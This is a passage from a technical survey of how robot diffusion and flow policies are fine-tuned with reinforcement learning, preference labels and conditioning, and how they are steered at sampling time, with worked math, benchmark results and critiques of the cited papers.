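At each denoising step, the sampler computes a mean μ_θ and adds random noise to it. The gradient of the log-density with respect to that mean is (A^(k−1) − μ_θ)/σ_k², which is the added noise divided by the variance. If a chunk scores well, training shifts the means in the direction of the noise that led to it. For a single steering command with σ = 0.1, where positive values steer right, suppose noise of +0.05 leads to a score 1 above average. The gradient multiplied by that difference is +5. If noise of −0.05 leads to a score 1 below average, the product is again +5 because both signs flip, so either trial trains the policy to steer further to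 the right.

Subtracting an average from the scores, as in this example, makes the gradient estimate much less noisy without biasing it. The average is usually a value function V(s), the expected future reward from situation s. The reward obtained minus V(s) is an estimate of the advantage.

A policy gradient can safely use a chain's probability in place of the chunk's, whereas *RoDiF* could not. The gradient of a chunk's log-probability equals the average gradient of the chain log-probabilities over all chains that end at that chunk, so averaging over sampled chains gives the correct gradient on average, though with more noise. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result for policies that observe only part of their surroundings and collect rewards over time.

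### Nesting the chain inside the task

A robot generates many chunks of actions during a task, and an early chunk can determine whether the task succeeds much later. *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (Ren, Lidard et al., 2024) handles this by nesting the denoising chain within the task's time steps. Its method, DPPO, builds on DDPO, which treated denoising in image generators as a series of decisions.

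In DPPO, each denoising step is one decision. The situation is the pair (s_t, A_t^(k+1)), where s_t is the robot's observation and A_t^(k+1) is the current noisy chunk. The action is the slightly cleaner chunk A_t^k. The reward is zero until k = 0, when the robot executes the chunk, collects the task's reward and observes s_(t+1). The sampler then draws fresh noise for the next chunk. The full-length Push-T rollout of 38 chunks, with ten denoising steps each, becomes a single sequence of 380 decisions.

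DPPO then applies proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. For every decision, let ρ be the probability of the recorded step under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and let Â be the estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Â )

With c = 0.1 and a positive advantage, raising the probability of a step by more than 10% brings no further gain, so one lucky rollout cannot pull the policy far. The advantage in DPPO is

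Â = γ_d^k × (discounted reward from time t onward − V(s_t))

The factor γ_d lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to early, noisy steps. At γ_d = 0.9, the step at k = 9 has a weight of 0.39 and the final step has a weight of 1. V depends only on the robot's situation, not on the partly denoised chunk. Ren and colleagues found that this made training more stable.

DPPO can freeze the early denoising steps and train a copy of the network for the last few, which saves time and memory without lowering final performance. The usual noise schedule reduces the noise to about 0.0001 by the end of denoising, too little for the robot to explore, so DPPO keeps the noise above a floor of between 0.01 and 0.1 while collecting data. It also never uses a standard deviation below 0.1 when computing probabilities, because tiny variances make the gradients explode. When the floor for collecting data is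 below 0.1, the computed probabilities therefore differ slightly from the sampler's, by design.

Earlier researchers had doubted that this would work, because the gradient becomes noisier as the number of decisions multiplies. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, still lists the very long horizon as DPPO's drawback. It describes an alternative from *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025), which fixes all the noise in advance and passes gradients back through the whole denoising chain. Denoising then becomes one deep network, so the task has 38 decisions again.

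### What trial and error added

Ren and colleagues used rewards that the simulator computes, such as 1 for completing the task. Their experiments test how well a diffusion policy can learn from a score, but provide little evidence about learning the score from people.

DPPO outperformed six other reinforcement learning methods for diffusion policies on Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, though two of the six were competitive at simulated walking and hopping. On the hardest Robomimic task, which requires two arms to transport an object, DPPO succeeded in over 90% of runs when the policy received object positions. DPPO also learned the task from camera images, whereas a conventional policy that outputs a single Gaussian, trained by PPO from images, started at 0% and never improved.

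Ren and colleagues trained policies on 50 simulated demonstrations of a furniture-assembly task, attaching a table leg. They fine-tuned the policies in simulation, then ran them on a real arm with no further training. DPPO succeeded in 16 of 20 real trials. The Gaussian policy succeeded in 88% of trials in simulation but failed every trial on the real arm, where it moved jerkily. With an added imitation term to keep it close to the demonstrations, it succeeded 53% of the time in simulation and 50% on the real arm. Twenty trials on one task is a small sample, but the gap between 16 successes and none is too large to be chance. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) applies DPPO to a humanoid robot, fine-tuning the policy in a simulator whose properties vary at random so that it can transfer to the real machine without real training data.

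Ren and colleagues looked for the reason in a task much like the obstacle example. An arm had to cross a table full of obstacles, the demonstrations contained two routes, and only the topmost route earned a reward. In the first round of trials, the diffusion policy's attempts spread widely but stayed near the demonstrated routes. The Gaussian policy's attempts scattered with less structure, and those of a policy that mixes several Gaussians covered a smaller area. They suggest that the diffusion policy explores this way because each denoising step adds new noise and then pulls the chunk back toward the data.

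That pull also limits what trial and error can find. As with the tilted policy, a robot that never tries waiting cannot learn to wait, however high waiting would score. DPPO was no better than a Gaussian policy at learning from scratch, and it did slightly worse on one lamp-assembly task, where Ren and colleagues suspect that wilder exploration would have helped. It also fell short of near-perfect success on simulated kitchen tasks with incomplete demonstrations. So a policy can improve beyond its data, but mostly by finding behaviour close to that data.

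DPPO also needs a lot of experience. On simulated running tasks, methods that reuse old data needed far fewer samples. DPPO still took less time to train in several comparisons because it can run many simulations in parallel, which is not possible on a physical robot. *OGPO* (2026), a later method for fine-tuning the whole policy, uses DPPO as a baseline and aims to learn from fewer samples.

### Adding noise to flow policies

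The derivation relies on random denoising steps, which a flow-matching policy lacks. We can still estimate the chunk's probability from how the velocity field stretches space, but Zhang and colleagues point to two sources of error. The estimate of the stretching is random, and the sampler's finite steps only approximate the continuous path. The second error is largest with very few steps, which is when flow policies are fastest.

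Their method, ReinFlow, adds noise to every step:

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ v_θ(A^τ, O) + σ_φ(A^τ, O, τ) z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_φ is a small second network that decides how much of it to add. Each step is now Gaussian with mean A^τ + δ v_θ, and the policy gradient applies as before. The probabilities are exact for any number of steps, even one. Both networks train on the same objective, so the policy learns how much to explore. Afterwards the noise network goes and the flow policy is deterministic again. (Flow-GRPO, for image models, also adds noise but does not learn how much.)

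The exact probabilities are those of the noisy policy, but the robot will run the policy without the noise. Zhang and colleagues observed that the noise shrinks by itself as the success rate approaches 100%, so the two policies should be close by the end of training on tasks that the robot masters.

In simulated walking and running tasks, ReinFlow raised the reward of flow policies by 135% on average and took 83% less time than DPPO. On three simulated Robomimic tasks with camera input, it raised the success rate by 46% on average, to about DPPO's level. It needed one denoising step on two of these tasks and four on the third, compared with five for DPPO.

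The size of the noise mattered more than any other setting. With a constant standard deviation of 0.01, a simulated four-legged robot stayed at the level of its base policy. With noise above a certain threshold, it soon found behaviour that earned three times the reward. A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained policy also held learning back, and weakening it let a simulated humanoid improve. These results would be expected when the reward measures everything that matters, but they are a poor guide to what happens when it measures a user's preference and leaves out the task itself.

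### A reward learned from 1,024 comparisons

Chen and colleagues tested that second case. Their method, FDPP, learns a reward from human labels and then fine-tunes a diffusion policy with PPO, on two simulated tasks and three preferences:

- In Push-T, the robot's pusher should stay out of a region at the bottom right of the workspace.
- In block stacking, a seven-jointed arm should place a red block with its centre close to that of the green block below.
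- In the same stacking task, it should turn the red block to line up with the green one.

The base policies were trained on demonstrations collected without regard to these wishes. To learn a reward, Chen and colleagues ran the base policy, drew pairs of single states from its rollouts and had a person judge which state was better or whether the two were equal. They trained each reward model r̂ on 1,024 pairs using the Bradley-Terry model. The reward of a chunk is the sum of r̂ over the states the robot passes through while executing it.

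The gradient is the one derived above, with this sum in place of R. Unlike DPPO, which nests the chain, FDPP uses a decision process that ends when the chunk is finished. A chunk therefore gets credit only for states reached during its own execution. If an early chunk sends the pusher towards the forbidden region and a later chunk moves it inside, only the later chunk loses reward.

| Preference | Measure of the preference | Success at the task | Average length of a run |
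|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, avoid the region | 0% → 100% of runs avoid it | 98% → 90% | 58 → 120 steps |
| Stacking, centre the block | 3.91 → 0.94 cm off centre at the end | 88% → 92% | 122 → 131 steps |
| Stacking, line up the block | 33.0° → 21.2° misaligned at the end | 88% → 96% | 122 → 118 steps |

The first row of the table treats the paper's Push-T figures as the percentage of runs that avoid the undesirable region. The paper describes them as the percentage that enter it, which would mean that fine-tuning sent every run into the region, but the pictured rollouts and the rest of the text show the opposite.

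Avoiding the region lowered the success rate somewhat and doubled the length of the average run, because the pusher had to take a longer route. Success was higher with both stacking preferences. A well-centred or well-aligned block is more likely to stay where the arm puts it, so meeting either preference also helps with the task. Chen and colleagues write that stacking runs also became shorter, but their figures support this only for alignment, and even there the arm held the block in the air for longer. The paper does not give the number of runs behind the success rates. If it was 50, the Push-T drop amounts to four runs and could be due to chance, though the longer route makes a real drop plausible.

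The reward contains nothing about pushing the block to its target, so only a penalty keeps the policy competent at it. FDPP uses the reverse KL divergence from the base policy. Since nobody can compute this for whole chunks, the method substitutes an upper bound, the sum of the divergences at the individual denoising steps. For two Gaussians with equal variance, each of these is

‖μ_θ − μ_pre‖² / (2σ_k²)

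where μ_pre is the base policy's mean. The objective to maximise should then be the expected reward minus α times this sum. The printed formula has a plus sign, which would pay the policy for drifting away. (The paper also places the reward at the first denoising step in one equation and at the last in the text. The gradient is the same either way.)

Chen and colleagues varied α, the weight on the penalty, and the effects they describe are consistent with a minus sign in front of the penalty term. In Push-T, a large α left the policy almost unchanged, and the pusher still entered the region. Lowering α brought the behaviour closer to what the learned reward favours, but when α was small, task success fell sharply because the policy lost the ability to push the block. Someone therefore has to find an intermediate value for each preference. The pattern was less regular in stacking, perhaps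 because the preference already rewards some of what the task requires.

FDPP is the most direct evidence that this pipeline can align a diffusion policy, but it is an easy test. A few lines of code could measure each of the three preferences, so the experiments show that a reward model can recover a simple rule from human labels, but not how the method handles a preference that nobody can write down.

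A learned score can be unreliable for new behaviour. In Push-T, the learned reward stayed near zero at places the base policy had never visited, because no labels came from there. If the forbidden region scores below zero, an unvisited corner scores higher than the region only because the model has no labels for that corner. The KL penalty discourages the policy from going there, but it does so by keeping the policy close to its existing behaviour.

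### Asking for a high score

Conditioning avoids policy gradients. A score model labels every recorded chunk with a value c, such as "good" or "speed 0.8", and the policy learns by ordinary denoising to produce chunks given the observation and c. At run time, the user supplies the value they want. Poor behaviour stays in the training data under a low label, so the policy can learn from it without reproducing it by default.

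Conditioning on "good" alone may be too weak. Suppose again that the base policy passes on the right 20% of the time, and that 90% of right-hand passes and 30% of left-hand ones are labelled "good". Only 43% of the good passes are on the right, because most passes in the data are on the left.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans introduced for image generation, strengthens the request. In training, the program sometimes hides the label, so that one network learns both a conditional noise estimate ε_θ(A^k, O, c) and an unconditional one ε_θ(A^k, O). The sampler then combines them:

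ε̃ = (1 + w) ε_θ(A^k, O, c) − w ε_θ(A^k, O)

At w = 0 this is ordinary conditional sampling. A positive w moves the estimate further in the direction in which the label changed it. Since predicted noise is a negative multiple of the gradient of the log-probability, the combination corresponds to sampling from

p(a|O) × ( p(a|O,c) / p(a|O) )^(1+w)

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is proportional to the probability that chunk a earns the label c. Guidance therefore also reweights the base policy, using the probability of a good label instead of the exponential of a reward. In the example, w = 1 raises the share of right-hand passes to 69%, and w = 3 raises it to 95%. In practice the correspondence is approximate, because combining estimates at high noise levels is not the same as adding noise to the reweighted distribution.

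### Qualities that people can rank

A user may want a robot to walk faster today and more naturally tomorrow, and retraining for each change is slow. *AlignDiff* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes behaviour by several attributes and lets the user set each one. The attributes for a simulated two-legged walker are speed, torso height, stride length, preference for the left or right leg, and humanness (how much it moves like a person), which has no obvious formula.

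One hundred crowd workers supplied 4,000 labels for each of three simulated robots. Workers watched pairs of three-second videos and said which robot showed more of each attribute. A transformer then learned to score the strength of each attribute across a whole trajectory from 0 to 1, using a separate Bradley-Terry comparison for each attribute. Scoring whole trajectories matters because a single moment contains little information about stride or humanness.

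This attribute model labels a large collection of recorded behaviour, and a diffusion model learns to generate trajectories given the strengths. The diffusion model is a planner, slightly different from a diffusion policy in that it produces a stretch of future motion from which the robot executes only the first step. A mask marks the attributes the user cares about, and masking all of them gives the unconditional estimate for guidance. At run time the planner generates several candidates, and the attribute model selects the one closest to the request. (The paper says to maximise the squared distance from the request, where it must mean minimise.)

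AlignDiff beat three baselines on an evaluation measure that came from the attribute model, but this comparison favours AlignDiff because it uses the same model to select plans. The human evaluation is better evidence. Dong and colleagues set an attribute to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, shuffled the three videos and asked people to put them in order. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 evaluators. Guessing would produce the right order one time in six. In the table below, "scripted" means that a program made the training comparisons from physical quantities such as measured speed.

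| Robot | AlignDiff, scripted labels | AlignDiff, human labels | Best baseline, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 85% | 95% | 33% |
| Walker | 70% | 94% | 59% |
| Humanoid | 66% | 66% | 28% |

For humanness alone, evaluators found the right order 93% of the time for the walker and 73% for the humanoid. FDPP's experiments don't include a learned score of this kind, for a quality that people recognise but cannot easily define. Human labels also led to better sorting than scripted ones for the hopper and the walker, even though a script measures speed without error. People may notice visible differences that the script doesn't measure.

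The quality of the recorded behaviour mattered more than the number of labels. On the hopper, cutting the scripted labels from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered the automatic measure by about 1%, and cutting them to 500 lowered it by 16%. When random motion made up half of the walker's data, the measure fell from 0.63 to 0.38.

AlignDiff's flexibility depends on that data. Dong and colleagues built the dataset by training 32 policies for the walker and 40 for the humanoid, with randomly chosen target speeds and heights. The planner could then follow requests that changed during a run, and it produced some combinations of speed and height that fell between the recorded ones. Demonstrations of a single household task rarely contain such a range, and conditioning alone cannot widen it.

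### Advantage conditioning on real robots

RECAP, a method from Amin and colleagues, combines conditioning with new experience. The robot performs tasks, a value function labels what it did, the policy trains on the labelled experience, and the cycle repeats. The policy is a large vision-language-action model that generates actions by flow matching.

People mark each run as a success or a failure. The reward is −1 for every time step, 0 for finishing successfully and a large negative number for failing. The value of a situation in a successful run is therefore minus the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction.

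The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the network predicted. Suppose the network predicts 100 steps to go, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The prediction fell by 20 steps while the robot used only 10, so the advantage is +10. If the new prediction had been 95, the advantage would have been −5. Actions with an advantage above a threshold receive the text "Advantage: positive" in the policy's input, and the others receive "Advantage: negative". Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. On the real task, the policy receives the positive label.

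Raising the threshold is an alternative to guidance. In the obstacle example, a higher threshold might label 60% of right-hand passes good but only 5% of left-hand ones. Requesting "good" then produces right-hand passes 75% of the time without guidance. Amin and colleagues preferred raising the threshold because strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of what the policy can produce, which makes the robot move aggressively.

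The tests covered jobs lasting several minutes: folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes for a factory. Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and on a varied laundry task, and roughly halved the failures. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

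Trial and error can produce such gains without any human corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds of 300 autonomous runs each. The box task used 600 autonomous runs and 360 runs with corrections in each round. Its successes per hour fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second, so early results can be misleading.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same laundry data with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more heavily, and with a PPO variant related to DPPO. Neither method improved the starting policy much, and RECAP did far better. Amin and colleagues consider the comparison slightly generous to the other two methods, because the data came from RECAP's improving policies. But this also put PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO is designed to learn from fresh data collected by the policy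 it is training. On old data, it needed such tight limits on each update that it learned little. The result shows that conditioning makes better use of a fixed batch of robot experience, but it does not contradict DPPO's results in simulation.

Speed and completion are not matters of taste, but the definition of success can include a preference. In one experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if its collar was centred and faced up, and each run began from a position in which the starting policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 runs each, the robot met this standard 97% of the time. People only had to judge the finished shirts, without giving corrections or new demonstrations. Teaching this one preference for one orange T-shirt took 1,200 runs on a real robot, far more than the 60 demonstrations per fold in the cloth experiments with direct training, although those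 policies were much less reliable.

RECAP still needs people to judge runs and reset the scene. Its exploration is also mostly greedy, so the robot discovers new solutions only through the randomness already in its policy or through human correction. *ExToken* (2026) restates RECAP's objective and studies more structured exploration.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that π0.7, one of Physical Intelligence's newer models, folded clothes on a pair of industrial arms, though its training examples of folding came only from much smaller arms. This result concerns transfer between robots, not learning from a score. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces that the company has opened its latest models to outside developers, who can upload data from their own robots and fine-tune the models on it.

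## The case for steering a frozen policy as it samples

Training on comparisons or on a score fixes the robot's behaviour before it starts work, but many requirements become known only later. For example, a user may point at the other bowl, or someone may leave a box where the arm usually passes. Steering changes how actions are sampled and leaves the weights frozen, so the robot can respond in the middle of a run and return to its usual behaviour afterwards.

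Retraining for every such wish would be impractical, since a single folding preference can take 60 demonstrations or 1,200 robot runs. *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining is also the wrong remedy, because a robot that can put a cup in the middle of a table but fails near the edge has the motor skill and lacks only a way to adapt it. *DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) objects to policies that take a goal as input, because their designers have to foresee the goals during training. *PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds that updating all the weights of a large policy is resource-intensive and may damage abilities from pretraining.

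### Adding a gradient to each denoising step

Suppose that J(A) scores an action chunk and that a program can differentiate it. Tilting the base policy by exp(sJ) adds s∇J to the gradient of its log-probability. The predicted noise is that gradient times −√(1 − ᾱ_k²), so guidance replaces the network's output with

ε̂ = ε_θ(O, A^k, k) − s √(1 − ᾱ_k²) ∇J(A^k)

and leaves the rest of the sampler alone. The strength s plays the part of 1/β. For flow matching, the sampler adds λ∇J to the velocity. Unlike classifier-free guidance, this works on a policy that never saw a label in training. *VG-Steer* (2026) observes that recent robot methods share this machinery and differ mainly in where J comes from.

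The rule is only approximate, because J describes finished chunks and A^k is a noisy one. To sample from the tilted policy, each denoising step needs the gradient for the tilted policy's own noisy chunks. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what that is. Write q(A^k|A^0) for the noising process. The tilted policy's density at noise level k is proportional to

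∫ q(A^k|A^0) π_ref(A^0|O) exp(r(A^0)/β) dA^0

By Bayes' rule, the first two factors equal the base policy's density at A^k times the probability that A^k came from A^0. The base density does not depend on A^0 and moves outside the integral, which leaves

π_new(A^k|O) ∝ π_ref(A^k|O) exp(J_k(A^k)), where J_k(A^k) = log E[ exp(r(A^0)/β) | A^k ]

The average is over all clean chunks that could have produced the noisy one. Lu and colleagues call −J_k the intermediate energy, and its gradient is the exact guidance.

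Earlier methods used one of two approximations. Some trained a network with a squared-error loss to predict the reward from a noisy chunk, which gives the average of r/β instead of the log of the average of exp(r/β). Others estimated the clean chunk and scored the estimate.

In the obstacle example, suppose passing on the right is worth 1 and passing on the left 0, with β = 0.25, and let p be the probability that a given noisy chunk came from a right-hand pass. The exact J_k is log(1 + 53.6p), whose slope in p falls from 35 at p = 0.01 to 1.1 at p = 0.9. The averaged version is 4p, whose slope is always 4, so its push toward the right-hand pass is too weak when that pass looks unlikely and too strong when it is nearly certain. Scoring an estimated clean chunk has a different problem, because the estimate averages the two routes. At p = 0.2 this gives a steering command of −0.6, which runs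 into the obstacle.

Contrastive energy prediction trains a network f to output J_k up to a constant. For one situation, it draws several chunks from the base policy, adds noise to each, and minimises

−Σ_i w_i log( exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j) ), where w_i = exp(r_i/β) / Σ_j exp(r_j/β)

The network takes only the noisy chunks as input, while the weights w are computed from the clean ones. Lu and colleagues prove that a version with unnormalised weights yields the exact gradient, given unlimited data and network capacity. The normalised version above is slightly biased but trains more stably, and the bias shrinks as the number of chunks grows.

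On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour from simulated robots, the exact method averaged 78.3 in mazes that a four-legged robot has to cross, compared with 74.2 for a baseline that picks among 32 sampled actions. On walking and running tasks, it averaged 86.6, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser, a planner whose guidance uses the squared-error shortcut. Diffuser differs in other ways too, so the gap is not all due to the shortcut. A two-dimensional toy problem isolates the shortcut's effect better, and there the exact method's advantage was largest when the tilt was strong.

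Exact guidance requires training a new network for every reward before the robot starts work, which removes much of the reason for steering. Most of the robot methods use approximate guidance so that they can follow an objective specified at run time.

### Pointing, sketching and nudging

Users can specify an objective most directly with a gesture. In an example from MIT News, a robot narrowly misses a soapy bowl in the sink, and the user can correct it by pointing to the bowl on a screen, tracing a path to it, or pushing the arm. *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (Wang, Wang et al., 2024) uses each of these gestures to guide sampling. For a point, the sampler favors paths with a smaller average distance to that point. For a sketch, it favors paths with a smaller distance from the sketch, summed over the path. A push overwrites the first part of the plan, and the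 policy completes the rest.

Steering a policy toward what the user wants can make its motions less workable. In a simulated block-stacking task, guidance at all 100 denoising steps made the robot go for the intended block in 86% of trials, but it completed the pick and place in only 15%. The sampler had bent the path to resemble the user's sketch instead of the straight paths in the training data. Switching guidance off for the last 50 steps kept 83% on the intended block and raised completion to 84%. Guidance in the early steps alone can therefore determine which block the robot goes for and leave the details of the motion to the policy.

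Wang and colleagues explain that ordinary guidance roughly samples from a sum of the policy and objective distributions, so some samples meet the user's objective but are unlikely under the policy. Their remedy, stochastic sampling, repeats each noise level several times. After a guided step, the sampler estimates the clean path, adds noise back to the same level and denoises again. The repeated steps bring the samples closer to the product of the two distributions, which is high only where both are high.

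In a simulated maze, some of the sketched paths ran through walls. With stochastic sampling, the policy's paths were on average 0.12 from the sketch, compared with 0.28 without steering, and only 1% collided. With ordinary guidance, the average distance was 0.18 and 6% collided. Stochastic sampling ran the network four times at each of ten noise levels, so each plan took 40 passes instead of 10.

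The real-world test used a toy kitchen in which a robot could put a bowl in the microwave or the sink. While the robot made 7 decisions per second, users tried to switch it from the skill it had begun to another.

| Steering | Switched as the user wished | Executed the skill successfully | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 90% | 34% |
| Ordinary guidance, weak | 37% | 82% | 32% |
| Stochastic sampling | 71% | 73% | 55% |
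| Pushing the arm by hand | 89% | 37% | 30% |

Ordinary guidance had to stay weak because stronger settings produced incoherent paths. Pushing the arm almost always conveyed the user's choice, but it left the arm in positions from which the policy could not recover. Even the best method failed more often than the unsteered policy, so a user gives up some reliability for control. Wang and colleagues list the computation that sampling requires as a limitation and leave a proper user study to later work.

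### Objectives from pictures, code and outcomes

A point on a screen can't express "open the drawer, but leave the switch alone". Du and Song let the user supply pictures of desired and undesired outcomes. A separate dynamics model h takes the current camera image o and an action chunk, and predicts what the scene will look like at the end, in the feature space of an image encoder φ. The objective is

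J = log Σ_i exp(−‖φ(g_i⁺) − h(φ(o), A)‖²/σ) − log Σ_j exp(−‖φ(g_j⁻) − h(φ(o), A)‖²/σ)

where g⁺ are the desired outcomes, g⁻ the undesired ones, and σ sets how sharply the score falls with distance. The first sum behaves like a soft maximum, so the robot only has to come close to one desired picture. Du and Song train h on noisy chunks, since guidance will query it on them. Because h learns by squared error, its output for a noisy chunk is an average over possible outcomes, and the approximation error described above remains.

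In CALVIN, a simulated desk with a drawer, a switch, a button and a cabinet, DynaGuide produced the target behaviour in 70% of runs on average, 8.7 times as often as the unsteered policy. When the example pictures showed the right drawer position but a random arm position, it did 5.4 times as well as a policy trained to take a goal picture as input. On a real robot arm with a publicly available policy, it succeeded in up to 80% of runs. The dynamics model needs its own training data, but unstructured recordings of the robot handling objects are enough. Each guided step also requires a backward pass through the model.

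VLS gets its objective from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input. Given the scene and an instruction, the model picks out the relevant objects, divides the task into stages, and writes a short program for each stage that scores a chunk by distances and angles between three-dimensional points. The gradient passes through this program rather than the vision-language model, so the vision-language model doesn't have to run at every denoising step. The sampler pushes a batch of chunks apart early on, guides each one, and repeatedly replaces low-scoring chunks with copies of high-scoring ones.

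In CALVIN, VLS succeeded in 94% of runs with movable blocks and 87% of runs with the desk's fixed parts, 15 to 25 percentage points above DynaGuide and the gesture-based method. Liu and colleagues also steered π0.5, a large flow-matching policy from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO-PRO, which moves objects or changes instructions after training. Steering raised overall success from 24% to 37%. When objects were moved, success rose from 16% to 45% on one group of tasks but only from 41% to 42% on another.

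The argument that the skills are already there needs qualifying, because nearly two thirds of the steered runs still failed. Either some skills are missing or the generated objectives often fail to bring them out. On a real arm, VLS raised performance on familiar tasks from 50% to 69%. When an unfamiliar mug replaced a banana, the policy scored 0% alone and 40% with VLS over 20 trials, with half credit for grasping the right object. Liu and colleagues name slow sampling as the main limitation, and larger batches improve success but slow sampling further.

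Sometimes the user has no particular wish beyond fewer failures. Wang, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *PPGuide*, learn an objective from nothing more than whether each recorded run succeeded. One network predicts the outcome of a run from all its chunks and, in doing so, learns how much attention each chunk deserves. Chunks with high attention get the label "relevant to success" or "relevant to failure", depending on how the run ended, and the rest count as irrelevant. A small classifier learns these labels, and its gradients push the sampler toward the first group and, more strongly, away from the second. (The printed update has these signs the other way round, which would steer toward failure and is presumably a misprint.)

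The base policies were trained on a tenth of the usual demonstrations. Across eight simulated tasks and two versions of each policy, PPGuide raised average success from 48% to 53%. It helped in 14 of the 16 cases, but the figures are the best from a search over settings, which favors the method. Guiding every other denoising step halved the extra computation and lowered success by half a percentage point. Stochastic sampling, which had helped so much with gestures, lowered average success here, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

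### A preference model as the guide

Preferences can supply the gradient too. In PreferenceFlow, a person watches the robot and takes over when it is about to fail. The software pairs each stretch of human correction with a chunk that the frozen policy generates from the same starting state, and labels the human one as preferred. A preference model F learns from these pairs by the Bradley-Terry formula. At run time, the sampler estimates the finished chunk from the current velocity,

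Â = A^τ + (1 − τ) v_θ(A^τ, O)

and takes the guided step

A^(τ+δ) = A^τ + δ ( v_θ(A^τ, O) + λ ∇F(Â) )

The method takes the gradient only with respect to Â, the estimated clean chunk, so it does not need to backpropagate through the large policy. Tang and colleagues do not claim that this shortcut of scoring an estimate samples the tilted policy exactly.

Learning to rank chunks correctly does not ensure useful gradients, so training adds two terms. One penalises gradients above a set size, and the other pushes the gradient toward zero near demonstrated actions, where the robot needs no correction. Removing the first term cut success at the same guidance strength from 90.5% to 15%, and removing the second cut it to 5%. With both removed, the robot was too unstable to test unless the guidance was so weak that performance was no better than the base policy's.

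So steering may make the robot perform worse, even though the frozen weights preserve what the policy learned. Setting λ to zero reverses this immediately by restoring the base policy.

In all four test tasks, a robot arm inserts a connector into a port. π0.5 was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 50 demonstrations of each task, then frozen. The corrections came from another 50 runs per task, and a human controlled the arm for only two to five seconds in each. Each figure below comes from 200 real trials.

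| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| Frozen π0.5 | 69% |
| Gradient of a value function learned from successes and failures (QGF) | 76% |
| Starting noise learned from the corrections (FlowDAgger) | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuning the whole policy on the corrections | 84.5% |
| PreferenceFlow | 90.5% |
| Best of five chunks, ranked by PreferenceFlow's score | 92% |

PreferenceFlow's lead over fine-tuning is just under two standard errors, enough to conclude that steering can at least match retraining when both learn from the same corrections, though the evidence comes from one robot and one kind of task. Ten runs with corrections already raised success to 78.5%. When Tang and colleagues randomly flipped the preference labels, success fell to 63.5%, below the unsteered policy's rate.

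### Drawing several chunks and running the best

The method in the last row of the table uses no gradient. The policy draws five chunks, the preference model ranks them, and the robot executes the top-ranked one. Over 200 trials, this method and gradient guidance differ by only three successes, so they perform about equally well. Selection only requires the scores to be in the right order, and the robot executes only chunks that the policy produced without guidance.

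Steering also works with scores that are hard to differentiate. In *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026) predict what the cameras will see after each of ten candidate plans and have a vision-language reward model rank the predictions. They don't use gradients for this step because a gradient would have to pass back through the reward model, the prediction model and repeated runs of the policy, and they expected it to be unstable. They do use gradients for touch, where the prediction is short and the score is simple. After the ranking, their method adds some noise to the chosen plan's first few commands and denoises them again with guidance toward the desired contact, such as a light grasp.

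On three real tasks (wiping marks, inserting a peg and moving liquid with a pipette), the combined method raised overall success by 51% over the base policy and by at least 33% over steering with vision or touch alone. Adding the two scores and picking the best of ten did at least 20% worse. Each result in that comparison comes from 20 trials. The visual reward matched people's ranking of two runs about 85% of the time and the touch reward about 80%, so selection can work even with fairly unreliable rewards. The combined method took 0.05 seconds longer per chunk than adding the scores, and the prediction model required 250 extra robot runs.

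Selection can take much less computation than this. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model draws the desired path once, at the start of the run. Comparing five chunks with that path takes less than a millisecond, and the robot runs at 15 control steps per second on one graphics card. Computation grows in proportion to the number of chunks, but the card can process them together.

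*Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) points out that steering a frozen policy assumes the policy can already generate a good action and only struggles to choose it. The connector tasks fit this assumption, since the base policy succeeded 69% of the time. In the block-stacking task, selection never spoiled a motion, but the policy reached the intended block in only 33% of trials because the sampled batch often contained no path to it. Selection also doesn't help when every sample is alike. In the maze, a different type of policy that produced only one mode stayed 0.26 from the sketch with or without selection.

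For a strict constraint, selection becomes rejection sampling, in which the policy redraws until a chunk is safe. *CS-Pi* (2026) points out that this wastes almost every draw when safe chunks are rare, whereas moving a chunk to the nearest safe point can produce a motion the policy would never generate. It therefore moves the chunk to the nearest safe point, adds some noise and lets the policy denoise it again, repeating until a draw lands close enough to the safe set.

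### Choosing the starting noise

If the sampler adds no noise along the way, the starting noise w determines the action chunk, so a user can steer by choosing w. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a small second policy to make this choice. The method, DSRL, treats the diffusion policy as part of the environment. The small policy observes the situation and outputs w, the frozen policy turns w into a chunk, the robot executes it, and the small policy receives a reward. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with w as the action, so almost any algorithm can be used to train the small policy. *OGPO* describes the usual choice as an actor-critic method that reuses old experience, stored as records of situation, noise, reward and next situation.

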